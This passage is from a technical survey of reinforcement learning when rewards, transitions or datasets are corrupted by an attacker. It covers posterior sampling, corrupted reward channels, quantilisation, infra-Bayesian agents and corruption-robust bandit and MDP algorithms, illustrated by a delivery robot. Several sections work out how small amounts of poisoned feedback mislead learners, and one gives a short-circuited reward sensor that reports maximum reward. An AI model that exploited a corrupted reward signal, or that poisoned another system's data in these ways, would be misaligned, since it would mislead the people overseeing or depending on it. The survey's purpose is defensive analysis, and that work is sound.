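Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a regret bound for the same idea in MDPs. The agent draws one MDP at the start of each episode and follows that MDP's optimal policy until the episode ends. The proof uses the fact that, given the records so far, the true MDP and the sampled one have the same probability distribution. Their best achievable values are therefore equal on average, and the expected regret in episode k is

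E[ V(πₖ) in the sampled MDP − V(πₖ) in the true MDP ]

The regret is now written without the unknown optimal policy. It equals the value of the agent's current policy in the sampled MDP minus that policy's value in the true MDP. The agent collects data on this policy as it acts.

Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this method achieves the best possible rate for any prior. Over K episodes of H steps, its expected regret is of order

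√(|S| · |A| · H³ · K)

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with K.

This bound is an average over tasks drawn from the prior, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the agent may still learn slowly on some hard tasks. If the prior gives a task a probability of 1%, the regret on that task can be up to 100 times the average. The guarantee holds only if the true environment is among the candidates in the prior, an assumption called realizability. Goo and Hong also assume that every visit to a state produces a fresh observation from the true environment, which is false if someone has altered the records.

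### When forged and genuine records look alike

Suppose the robot's records show the bridge open on 40% of days. Either the bridge really is open that rarely, or its true probability is 0.8 and an attacker has made it look like 0.4. If q is the probability of an attack, the bridge's expected value is

0.4 · (1 − q) + 0.8 · q = 0.4 + 0.4q

This exceeds the road's 0.5 when q is above 0.25, so a moderate suspicion is enough to send the robot over the bridge.

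More records from the same source cannot help the robot to improve its estimate of q. Bayes' rule gives

new odds of an attack = old odds × P(records | attack) / P(records | no attack)

Both explanations give the records the same probability, so the ratio is 1, and q stays at the value the owner chose at the start, however many records arrive. Statisticians call such hypotheses non-identifiable.

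Thompson sampling doesn't help here either. With q = 0.2, the robot takes the bridge on a fifth of its trips forever. It loses an average of 0.24 per trip if the records are forged and 0.02 if they are genuine. Weighted by q, its expected loss is 0.064 per trip, slightly worse than the 0.06 for a robot that always takes the road. Occasional crossings would justify this extra loss only if they brought new information, but these only add more records from the same source.

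A robot that never considers an attack has q = 0. After 1,000 records, its posterior has a mean of about 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.015, so it treats the true value of 0.8 as practically impossible.

A single observation that the attacker cannot alter does change q. Suppose the owner walks to the bridge and finds it open. The probability of this is 0.8 if there was an attack and 0.4 if there wasn't, so the odds of an attack double. This raises q from 0.2 to 0.33, and the robot should switch to the bridge. If the owner finds the bridge closed, q falls to 0.08. The records can also change q if the attack leaves traces in them, such as the near-ties produced by a minimal attack on rewards.

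### Uncertainty sets built from a posterior

A posterior can also supply the uncertainty set for worst-case planning. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, centre the set on the posterior mean and make it just large enough to contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. Suppose the robot has 100 genuine records, and the bridge was open in 80. Under a uniform prior on the probability that the bridge is open, a 95% set runs from about 0.72 to 0.87. Even at 0.72, the bridge is better than the road, so the robot takes the bridge. With a fixed allowance of 0.4 in either direction, it would have stayed on the road.

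Sets like this are still larger than necessary because they protect every policy at once, while a planner needs protection only for the policy it will use. Petrik and Russell's second method, RSVF, therefore alternates between computing a policy and resizing the sets to suit the state values on which that policy depends. In a test on a single transition with a target confidence of 95%, RSVF overestimated the true value 5% of the time, as intended, whereas the ordinary Bayesian sets never did. In their tests on full MDPs, RSVF never overestimated either, so it was still too cautious.

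The guarantee assumes that the recorded next states come from the true transition probabilities. If 100 poisoned records show the bridge open 40 times, the 95% set runs from about 0.31 to 0.50. With 10,000 records in the same proportion, it shrinks to between 0.39 and 0.41. More poisoned data make the planner more confident without bringing the set any closer to the true probability of 0.8.

Petrik and Russell work with a fixed dataset, whereas Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, update the set of candidate environments while the agent acts. Their method, URBE, also adds random bonuses to uncertain actions to encourage exploration. They tested it on a small task with a safe action that gave a reward of 0.14 and risky actions that gave a reward of 1 with a probability that jumped between 0.001, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. A worst-case planner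 always chose the safe action, even when the risky ones were much better. URBE was less cautious, and it collected more reward than a similar method that made no allowance for adversarial changes.

For larger tasks, Derman and colleagues used a neural network version. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, they lengthened the pole from 0.75 to 1.25 during training. Their agent recovered its full reward, while an ordinary robust agent did not. But the network version keeps its uncertainty set fixed and learns only the exploration bonus, so this result is evidence for better exploration rather than for learning the set. The change to the pole was also real, so the agent's new data were accurate.

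Exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable in large tasks. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes the common shortcut of computing the posterior once from a stored dataset and then keeping it fixed. The agent can then no longer adapt, so if the dataset was poisoned, later clean observations cannot correct the posterior.

### Why treating rewards as evidence is not enough

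The robot's difficulty with forged records is a case of a more general result. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues add a corruption function C to the MDP, so that in each state s

observed reward = C(s, true reward)

The function might return the maximum reward in one state, regardless of the true reward there, and leave rewards in other states unchanged. Everitt and colleagues use the true rewards to measure the agent's regret in the worst task it considers possible.

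"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem: if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each task with a mirror image in which a true reward of R becomes 1 − R and the corruption function hides the difference. The agent sees the same rewards in both tasks, so it acts the same way. Its true rewards in the two tasks add up to 1 at every step, so anything it gains in one it loses in the other.

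In the mirror image of the two-route example, the road is still worth 0.5 but the bridge is worth 0.2. A robot that takes the bridge with probability x loses an average of 0.3(1 − x) per trip in the original and 0.3x in the mirror image. Choosing the route by a fair coin toss gives the smallest worst-case average loss, 0.15, compared with 0.3 for a robot that always takes the same route.

Everitt and colleagues then restrict the corruption by assuming that some states are known to be safe and that at most k of the others, the risky states, are corrupt. They also make the task easy by assuming that the agent can travel between any two states and stay in any state, and that high rewards are common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

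Bayesian agents can still do almost as badly as possible. Everitt and colleagues consider one agent that maximises its expected observed reward and another that uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. Each has some task where its long-run regret per step is

1 − 1 / (number of risky states)

even if only two states are corrupt. Suppose five risky states show rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the agent's prior leads it to settle in the state that shows 1. In another task with the same observed rewards, that state is really worth 0.2 and the one that shows 0.2 is really worth 1. The agent cannot tell the difference, so it loses 0.8 at every step. With 100 risky states, the loss can be 0.99.

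For the agent that treats rewards as evidence, the result holds for nearly every prior, except some very uniform ones. It is consistent with the guarantees for posterior sampling, which are averages over the prior and assume genuine data. An agent whose prior makes such swaps unlikely can still do well on average over that prior. But an attacker can deliberately pick a task that is unlikely under the prior, rather than drawing one from it at random.

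### Reports about one state from another

Part of the problem is that an ordinary agent learns a state's reward only by visiting it. If the reward signal is corrupt there, nothing the agent sees elsewhere will contradict it. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state receive reports about the rewards of other states. In their example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. From the kitchen, the robot could ask a person whether standing in the shower is really valuable.

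They assume that corruption depends on where the agent receives a report, not on which state the report describes. The agent can then learn all the true rewards if each state meets at least one of two conditions:

1. The agent can receive reports about it in a state known to be safe.
2. The agent can receive reports about it in more than 2k different states.

The second condition works by majority vote, because at most k of the reports are false and the genuine ones agree. If every state meets one of these conditions, the average regret of the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward falls to zero.

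Everitt and colleagues think some existing methods could meet these conditions. An agent might learn values from stories, which can describe any state, or from careful human evaluations in a safe laboratory. Learning from a supervisor's actions is less reliable because the actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. In one of their examples, the agent always misreads the supervisor's action in one state, concludes that the supervisor wants it to stay there, and has the maximum regret.

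If at most one source of reports is corrupt, the delivery robot needs three independent sources to be sure of the bridge's value. If the depot, the customers and the toll booth all report through one log that the attacker can edit, three matching reports are no better evidence than one.

### Choosing at random among good options

An agent without such reports can still reduce its risk through quantilisation, a method that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward will go wherever corruption has inflated it most. A random choice among many good states will usually avoid the few corrupt ones.

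Everitt and colleagues prove a bound for the same easy tasks. If at most k of the |S| states are corrupt, the chosen state is clean with probability at least 1 − k / ((1 − δ)|S|), and a clean choice is worth at least δ. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(k/|S|), which gives

long-run regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(k/|S|))²

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the bound is about 0.06, whereas the Bayesian agents' regret can be close to 1. If one state in 25 is corrupt, the bound is 0.36.

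The method was tested in a grid world with 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and the other tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
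| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values, still spent most of its time there. Choosing actions at random helps little if most of them lead back to the corrupt tile, so quantilisation randomises over destinations instead.

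At all three thresholds, only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile qualify. Choosing evenly among these tiles would give average rewards of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72 with one, two and four goals, and the results with two and four goals are close to these values. With one goal, agents using the two higher thresholds did far worse, so they apparently did not choose evenly. Results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed on it.

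Quantilisation needs many good options, but the delivery robot has only two routes. If the bridge appears to be worth 0.4, a robot with a threshold of 0.4 tosses a coin to choose between the bridge and the road and loses 0.15 per trip, while one with a threshold of 0.5 always takes the road. Everitt and colleagues also define a version for tasks where an agent can't earn reward by staying put. This version must first estimate the value of every policy, so they consider it impractical.

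### Leaving some uncertainty without a probability

The Bayesian robot's choice depends on q, which its owner may have no good way to set. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, lets an agent leave such a number out. The agent represents Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty without probabilities, as a set of probability distributions and judges each policy by its worst expected value over the set. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces such sets to Isaac Levi, who called a closed convex set of distributions a credal set, and to Peter Walley's general theory of imprecise probability.

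Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It can combine hypotheses in two ways. A classical mixture takes a weighted average of them, as in Bayesian inference. A Knightian mixture assigns no weights and uses the value under the worst hypothesis. The agent can nest the two, for example by averaging over the payout rates of a bandit's arms while using a Knightian mixture for whether a trap exists.

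The theory also has its own update rule. Each hypothesis gives a policy the value

λ · (expected reward) + b

where λ is the hypothesis's weight and b is an offset, which starts at 0. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds the reward it would have expected from them to b instead of discarding it. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

The earlier ferry example shows why this matters. Waiting at whichever pier the coin toss picks is worth 0.5, wherever the ferry leaves from. But once the coin has sent the robot north, an agent that considers only the worst case at that pier would give up for a reward of 0.1. With the offsets, before any rescaling, the comparison is:

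| Hypothesis | Wait at the north pier | Give up for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry leaves from the north | 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0 = 0.05 |
| Ferry leaves from the south | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.55 |
| Worst case | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The agent therefore waits, as it originally planned.

This rule does not solve the problem of forged records. If the robot treats a possible attack as Knightian uncertainty, the bridge is worth at least 0.4 and the road 0.5, so it takes the road, as it would under ordinary maximin. A Bayesian robot with q above 0.25 would take the bridge. The infra-Bayesian robot does better if the attacker makes a bad bridge look good.

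### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

When Aryal and colleagues gave their infra-Bayesian agent a single hypothesis set with ordinary weights, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. They then tested a choice between two arms whose payout probabilities could change at every step. The first stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its regret could reach 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for a Bayesian agent whose prior favoured the first arm. But a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also favour the second arm, so this advantage depends on the prior.

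The main experiment, the trap bandit, has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The agent doesn't know which arm is which, or whether the world is safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents give the risky world a prior probability. The table shows the total regret at the end of a run.

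| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960.0 | 65.0% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
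| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40.0 | 0.0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The greedy Bayesian agent's median regret was more than 60 times that of the infra-Bayesian agent when the prior was badly wrong, but the two tied when the prior was correct. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did much worse because it avoided the better arm almost every time.

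These figures fit a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm, so each pull loses 9.6 on average. In a safe world, avoiding the better arm loses 0.4 per pull. A greedy Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave more reward would avoid it if it thought the chance of a risky world was above 4%. The Bayesian agents failed because they were very confident in a wrong prior. A more cautious prior would have prevented most of the damage without any Knightian uncertainty, but the owner would have had to know that caution was needed.

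Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, where the reward depends on a prediction of the agent's policy. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. The result is relevant to attackers who anticipate what a learner will do, but the agent knew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

All of these tasks are stateless, so an action never affects the situation the agent faces next. The agent also handles only finitely many outcomes and a small number of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are linear, so the bounds do not guarantee that average regret per step will fall, however long the agent learns.

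### How much the theory guarantees

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) also uses credal sets, but obtains slower-growing regret by comparing the agent with a less demanding benchmark, the best reward it could guarantee if it knew which credal set applied. The agent's hypotheses can be incomplete descriptions, such as "the bridge is open on at least 70% of days", with no account of why it closes. If several hypotheses are true, an agent with low regret on all of them earns at least about as much as the highest reward that any of them guarantees. For example, a robot whose hypotheses include "at least 40%" and "at least 70%" would learn to earn about 0.7 per trip if both are true.

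For bandits, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves regret bounds that in some cases grow as √N over N rounds. It leaves open how to extend the results to MDPs and when a low-regret algorithm can run efficiently.

A low-regret agent can behave badly when its environment is more favorable than its hypotheses guarantee. Suppose customers sometimes tip the robot 1 per trip, but none of its hypotheses guarantees tips. A policy could drive the robot into the river, losing 0.5, whenever every customer so far has tipped. An adversary would have to keep paying tips of 1 to cause losses of 0.5, so it would do better to withhold the tips. The policy therefore has low regret under every hypothesis, but in a city where everyone tips, it would drive the robot into the river every day.

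Adding a hypothesis that guarantees frequent tips would rule out this policy, but similar gaps could remain for any other good fortune the hypotheses leave out. It is still unclear how to choose a set of hypotheses broad enough to prevent such failures and small enough to compute with. Irreversible mistakes are a further problem for both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian learners. If one first move leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, and the agent doesn't know which is which, no learning rule can guarantee low regret.

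## Learning when only a limited amount of feedback is corrupted

An agent can sometimes do without trusted data if it knows a limit on how much an attacker has altered. Suppose the delivery robot has records of 1,000 bridge crossings, of which 800 truly succeeded. The robot doesn't know the true number, but it knows that an attacker altered at most C outcomes. An attacker who wants to hide the bridge's value changes C successes to failures, leaving 800 − C recorded successes. The robot must allow for the possibility that C of these were really failures, so it can be sure of only 800 − 2C. This is more than half of the crossings as long as C is below 150. With C = 100, for example, the recorded success rate is 0.7, so the robot knows the true rate is at least 0.6, which is higher than the road's 0.5.

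If C = 200 and the records show 600 successes, the true number could be anywhere from 400 to 800. The attacker could have turned 200 failures into successes on a bridge that had only 400 successes, so the records are no longer enough to make the choice. Even genuine records vary by chance, and allowing 0.03 for this variation lowers the limit on C from 150 to 135.

The harm from corruption depends on how large C is relative to the amount of data. With 10,000 crossings and the same success rate, the limit rises from 150 to 1,500. A fixed budget therefore does less harm as genuine records accumulate, whereas an attacker who can always alter 20% of the records is as harmful after a million crossings as after a thousand.

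### How a few early changes defeat an optimistic learner

An online learner has a further problem, because false feedback also affects which data it collects next. Like UCB, many learners with good regret bounds are optimistic and take the action with the highest value that the data leave plausible. After n crossings, an optimistic robot might treat the bridge as worth at most

average reward + √(2 ln T / n)

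where T is the total number of trips it will make. The second term allows for chance. With T = 10,000, it falls just below 0.5 after 74 crossings. If an attacker reports all 74 as failures, a robot that knows the road's value concludes that the road is better. It never crosses again and loses 0.3 on each of the remaining 9,926 trips, or about 2,978 in total. The attacker has to alter only about 59 outcomes, because the other crossings would have failed anyway.

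*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) attributes this weakness to the fact that such learners base most of their decisions on a short initial exploration phase. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) points out that learners that permanently discard actions that look bad have the same weakness.

### Widening the confidence intervals

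If the robot knows C, it can protect itself by widening its interval. Altering C of n outcomes shifts the average by at most C/n, so the robot adds C/n to the allowance for chance. In the example, 59 altered outcomes of 74 add 0.8 to the bridge's highest plausible value, and the robot keeps crossing.

The wider interval also keeps bad actions plausible for longer. An action worse than the best by Δ now stays plausible until C/n falls to about Δ, which takes about C/Δ tries. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so the extra regret is about C per action, whatever Δ is.

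Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP*, prove that this approach works in MDPs. Their learner knows C, and its regret over K episodes is of order

√(|S| · |A| · K) + |S|² · |A| + C · |S| · |A|

apart from factors that depend on the number of steps per episode, H, and logarithms. They also prove that a penalty of order C · |A| is unavoidable even when there is only one state. A learner that tries every action at least C times can lose that much on the bad ones. If it tries some action fewer than C times, an attacker can falsify every one of those tries and hide that the action is the best, and the loss then grows in proportion to K.

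### Learners in layers

The amount of corruption, C, is usually unknown. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* deals with this by running several learners, called layers, on different amounts of the data. In a simple version, layer ℓ learns from a random 1/2^ℓ of the episodes. If 50 of 10,000 episodes are corrupt, layer 6 gets about 156 episodes, of which on average fewer than one is corrupt. This layer learns slowly but can correct the faster ones. With 5,000 corrupt episodes, layer 13 would be the first to average fewer than one corrupt episode, but it would get only about one episode in total.

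Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, extended the idea to MDPs. They allow corrupted rewards and transitions and assume bandit feedback, which means that the agent sees only the outcomes of the actions it takes. The extension had to overcome three difficulties:

1. In a bandit, a cautious learner can choose at random among all the actions that still look plausible. In an MDP, it may need a particular series of actions to reach an important state. With two plausible actions at each of 20 steps, random choices produce the right series about once in a million episodes. Each layer therefore chooses optimistically among the actions it has not ruled out.

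2. A slow layer may take different routes from a fast one and learn nothing about the states where the fast one makes mistakes. The algorithm therefore starts each episode with the fastest layer and, at every step, has a small chance of switching to a slower one for the rest of the episode. Slow layers then take over in the states that fast layers actually reach.

3. Optimistic learners stop choosing bad actions without ever proving them bad, so a slow layer would have nothing definite to pass on. Lykouris and colleagues' layers calculate a lower limit as well as an upper limit for each action's value. If an action's upper limit is below another's lower limit, the layer removes it from the choices of all faster layers for that episode.

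Over T episodes, the resulting regret is of order (1 + C)√T + C², ignoring the dependence on the size of the task. When the best action in each state is clearly better than the others, the √T factor can shrink to a logarithm of T.

Chen and colleagues removed the product of C and √T from the regret bound. Their method builds on Gupta and colleagues' bandit algorithm, treating every policy as an option and never discarding any. Policies that look bad get fewer trials, but testing continues in ever longer rounds, so early corruption makes up a shrinking share of the data. A policy that looked bad because of a few false records can therefore get more trials again later.

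Against an attacker who must act before seeing the chosen policy, their regret is of order

√T + (1 + Cₜ)(Cₜ + Cᵣ)

where Cᵣ and Cₜ are the total changes to rewards and transitions. If only the rewards are corrupt, the penalty is just Cᵣ. The squared term appears only when the attacker changes transitions. Against an attacker who can see the policy first, a second algorithm has regret of order √T + (Cₜ + Cᵣ)². Both algorithms have to consider a number of policies that grows exponentially with the number of states, so they are impractical for all but very small tasks.

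### Testing guesses about the budget

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm that achieves regret of order √T + C without being given C. It keeps several copies of a learner that needs a value for C, each with a different guess. The guesses start near √T and double each time, so with T = 10,000 they might be 128, 256, 512 and so on. The algorithm picks one copy at random to run in each episode. The copy with the lowest guess runs slightly more than half of the time, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth.

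A copy that runs an eighth of the time is exposed to only about an eighth of the corruption, so it can widen its intervals proportionally less. The performance lost to wider intervals is therefore about equal for all the copies, even though their guesses differ greatly.

The algorithm also compares the copies' rewards, adjusted for how often each one ran. If every guess is high enough, the copy with the lowest guess should do about as well as the others. If it does much worse, its guess must be too low, so the algorithm removes that copy and restarts with the rest. With C = 50, it will almost certainly keep the first copy throughout. With C = 5,000, it may remove copies one by one until the lowest remaining guess is 8,192. There are about log T possible guesses, so the restarts add only a logarithmic factor to the regret.

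The table shows the values of these bounds for T = 10,000 when rewards add up to at most 1 per episode. It omits constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the task. It also includes an earlier bound, from work on environments that change over time, that Wei and colleagues compare with their own.

| Method | Order of regret | C = 50 | C = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1 + C)√T + C² | 7,600 | 25.5 million |
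| Chen and colleagues | √T + C² | 2,600 | 25.0 million |
| Method for changing environments | √T + C^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | 1,810 | 8,037 |
| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 150 | 5,100 |

No learner can lose more than 10,000 here, so the figures in the millions are too large to be useful. Wei and colleagues' bound comes to 0.015 per episode when C = 50 and 0.51 when C = 5,000. A bound of 0.51 is useful in some tasks, but not for the delivery robot, which can never lose more than 0.3 per trip.

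The omitted factors also matter because they multiply the corruption penalty in Wei and colleagues' tabular bound by at least |S| · |A|. With ten states and two actions, C = 50 adds at least 1,000 to the bound instead of 50.

When the best policy beats every other by at least Δ, a second algorithm from the same paper reduces regret to order min(1/Δ, √T) + C. For the robot, 1/Δ is only 3.3, but the proof's constants exceed 10,000, so the bound is useful only for very long runs.

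### When the attacker sees the choice first

Wei and colleagues' penalty of order C matches the lower bound that Wu and colleagues proved, but it holds only if the attacker must fix each change before seeing the learner's current choice. Without that restriction, no learner can achieve √T + C for every unknown C.

The earlier attack that made the bridge appear worth 0.2 to an online learner shows why. The robot crossed at most 333 times in 10,000 trips, so the attacker's changes totaled at most 200. But the robot lost 0.3 on each of the other trips, of which there were at least 9,667, so it lost at least 2,900 in total. A regret of √T + C would have been at most 300.

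Wu and colleagues prove that if a learner that does not know C has regret of order √K + K^a · C^b for every C and K, then a + b/2 must be at least 1. This rules out an additive term of C, where a = 0 and b = 1, but not one of C², where a = 0 and b = 2. The square in Chen and colleagues' bound for this attacker is therefore unavoidable.

An attacker who must act before seeing which route the robot chooses has to make the bridge look bad every day, including the days when the robot takes the road. Wei and colleagues' budget, C, includes all of these changes. Lowering the bridge's apparent value by 0.6 on each of 10,000 days gives C = 6,000, so a loss of 2,900 is well within the bound.

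Wu and colleagues' upper bound shows that a learner that knows C can still do well against the stronger attacker. An owner who knows a reliable limit on the amount of tampering should therefore give it to the learner.

### Rewards that really change

These results all measure regret in the clean environment, whereas Jin and colleagues measure it in the corrupted ones. Their learner's regret is of order

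√T + Cₜ

however much the rewards change. If the transitions stay the same while rewards change by a total of 5,000 over 10,000 episodes, this comes to 100. Wei and colleagues' bound, converted to the same measure of regret, would be 5,100. The two measures differ by at most about the total corruption, so Jin and colleagues' result implies Wei and colleagues' bound, but the reverse is not true.

Jin and colleagues' learner uses a standard method for handling rewards that change, dividing each observed reward by an estimate of how likely the agent was to reach that state and take that action. If the delivery robot visits a depot on 1% of trips, each reward there counts 100 times to make up for the trips when the robot didn't observe that depot's reward. An attacker who alters the transitions makes the 1% estimate wrong, and the error is most serious in rarely visited states.

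Wider intervals for the transitions don't solve this, because the altered transitions in a single episode can lie far outside them. The learner therefore adds a bonus for states it is unlikely to reach. Ideally, the bonus would match the corruption in each episode, but the learner cannot observe that corruption, so it adds a full bonus for a limited number of episodes, enough for the total to cover Cₜ. A further step, similar to Wei and colleagues' use of several copies, removes the need to know Cₜ.

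The attacker in this setting chooses every reward and transition in advance, knowing the algorithm but not its random choices. The guarantee also becomes vacuous if Cₜ grows in proportion to T, because sublinear regret against fully adversarial transitions is impossible in general.

### Giving uncertain records less weight

In tasks with too many states to list, a learner has to generalise from shared features, and widening its confidence intervals is no longer enough. Wei and colleagues give an example with a single weight whose true value is 1. For the first C rounds, the learner chooses between features of 1 and −1, and the attacker reports rewards as if the weight were −1. After that, the attacker stops corrupting the rewards, but the learner chooses between much smaller features, ε and −ε.

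Each uncorrupted record now has only ε² times the weight of a corrupted one in a least-squares estimate, so the estimate stays negative for about C/ε² rounds. Widening the confidence interval does not help, because the interval is centred on the estimate and the optimistic choice still has the wrong sign. With C = 50, T = 10,000 and ε = 0.07, the learner chooses wrongly for essentially the whole run and loses about 1,500, whereas √T + C is 150. In general, the loss grows on the order of √(CT).

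Wei and colleagues could achieve a bound of √T + C in linear MDPs only with an algorithm that takes too long to run. A later approach, uncertainty weighting, gives less weight to records from situations the learner has little data on, because a false record does the most damage there. If U is the learner's uncertainty and c is the size of the corruption, a false record shifts the fit by an amount proportional to U · c. Dividing the record's weight by U/α, where α is a small number chosen by the designer, makes the shift proportional to α · c instead.

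Ye, He and colleagues (2024) adapted this to learners that model the transitions in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*. Their learner keeps a set of candidate models and favours those that make the weighted records most likely. Its uncertainty about a new record is

U = min { 1, max [ disagreement on the new record / √(λ + Σ squared disagreements on earlier records) ] }

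Here disagreement is the total variation distance between the current best model's predictions and another candidate's. The maximum is over all candidates, and λ is a small constant. If each route has its own feature, U is about 1/√n after n trips, so it falls from 1 near the start to 0.1 after 100 trips.

The regret is of order √T + C, with the corruption term C multiplied by H and by a measure of how varied the candidate models are. Ye and colleagues also prove that in linear MDPs with d features, corruption can cause any learner to have regret of order H · d · C, which matches the corruption term in their bound.

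These bounds assume that the agent knows the rewards and that the true model is among the candidates. The attacker can act after seeing the agent's action, but cannot cause a transition that would be impossible in the clean environment. Corruption is also measured differently, as the largest relative change in the probability of any outcome. Lowering the bridge's probability of being open from 0.8 to 0.4 triples the probability that it is closed, so each corrupted crossing adds 2 to the total corruption instead of 0.8. A budget of 50 covers only 25 of these crossings.

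### When a fixed fraction of the rewards is false

If the attacker can corrupt a fixed fraction ε of the feedback, C grows with the amount of data, and some error remains no matter how long the agent learns. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) proves that no algorithm can guarantee a policy closer than order ε to the optimum when an attacker can corrupt a fraction ε of episodes.

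In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2026) study a Q-learning agent that receives a false reward with probability ε on each step. The false reward can take any value. A single false reward of −1,000,000 would lower an ordinary average over 1,000 rewards by about 1,000.

Their method replaces the average with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme values. It also rejects any estimate outside a plausible range, which narrows as data accumulate. After T steps, the error in the learned action values is of order

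1/√T + √ε

apart from factors for the size of the task. A lower bound shows that no method can avoid an error of order √ε. The reason is that genuine rewards may also be extreme. A reward of 10 that occurs 1% of the time adds 0.1 to an action's average value, but an attacker who controls 1% of the rewards can fake or erase it. With ε = 0.01, the unavoidable error is therefore of order 0.1, and halving it requires reducing ε to a quarter.

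Trimming would not help the delivery robot much, because its rewards are only 0 and 1 and a false 0 looks like any other failure. The method also assumes that transitions are genuine, that ε is known and below one half, and that a fixed policy collects the data and keeps trying every action. Because the policy is fixed, an attacker cannot stop the agent from collecting more evidence about the bridge, as one could with the optimistic learner.

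### Corrupted datasets

An offline learner cannot collect more records where it suspects tampering, so the distribution of its data matters more. If a dataset is spread evenly over 100 state-action pairs, an attacker who can alter 0.5% of the records can alter half of those for a single pair. With 1%, they can replace them all. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a linear MDP with d features, no learner can avoid a worst-case loss of order d · ε when an attacker can alter a fraction ε of the records, even if the attacker changes only rewards.

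This is a serious problem for modern systems, which may have more features than records. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) assume that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and that the learner doesn't know which. The attacker can rewrite a fraction ε of the recorded episodes.

Their results cover two assumptions about the data. Under the stronger one, the data contain information about every combination of features. The weaker one requires only good coverage of the situations that the optimal policy meets. A number κ measures how well the data cover them, and lower is better. Under the weaker assumption, the loss from corruption is of order

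H³ · √(s · κ · ε)

compared with H³ · √(d · κ · ε) for Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method. With 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, this is about 32 times smaller.

Offline learners usually subtract a penalty from the value of each action that the data cover poorly. Tran and colleagues found that this can fail when most features are irrelevant, even without an attack. The learner doesn't know which features matter, so it penalises uncertainty about all of them, and the penalties overwhelm the values. Their method instead cautiously estimates the value of a whole policy, then uses that estimate to improve the policy.

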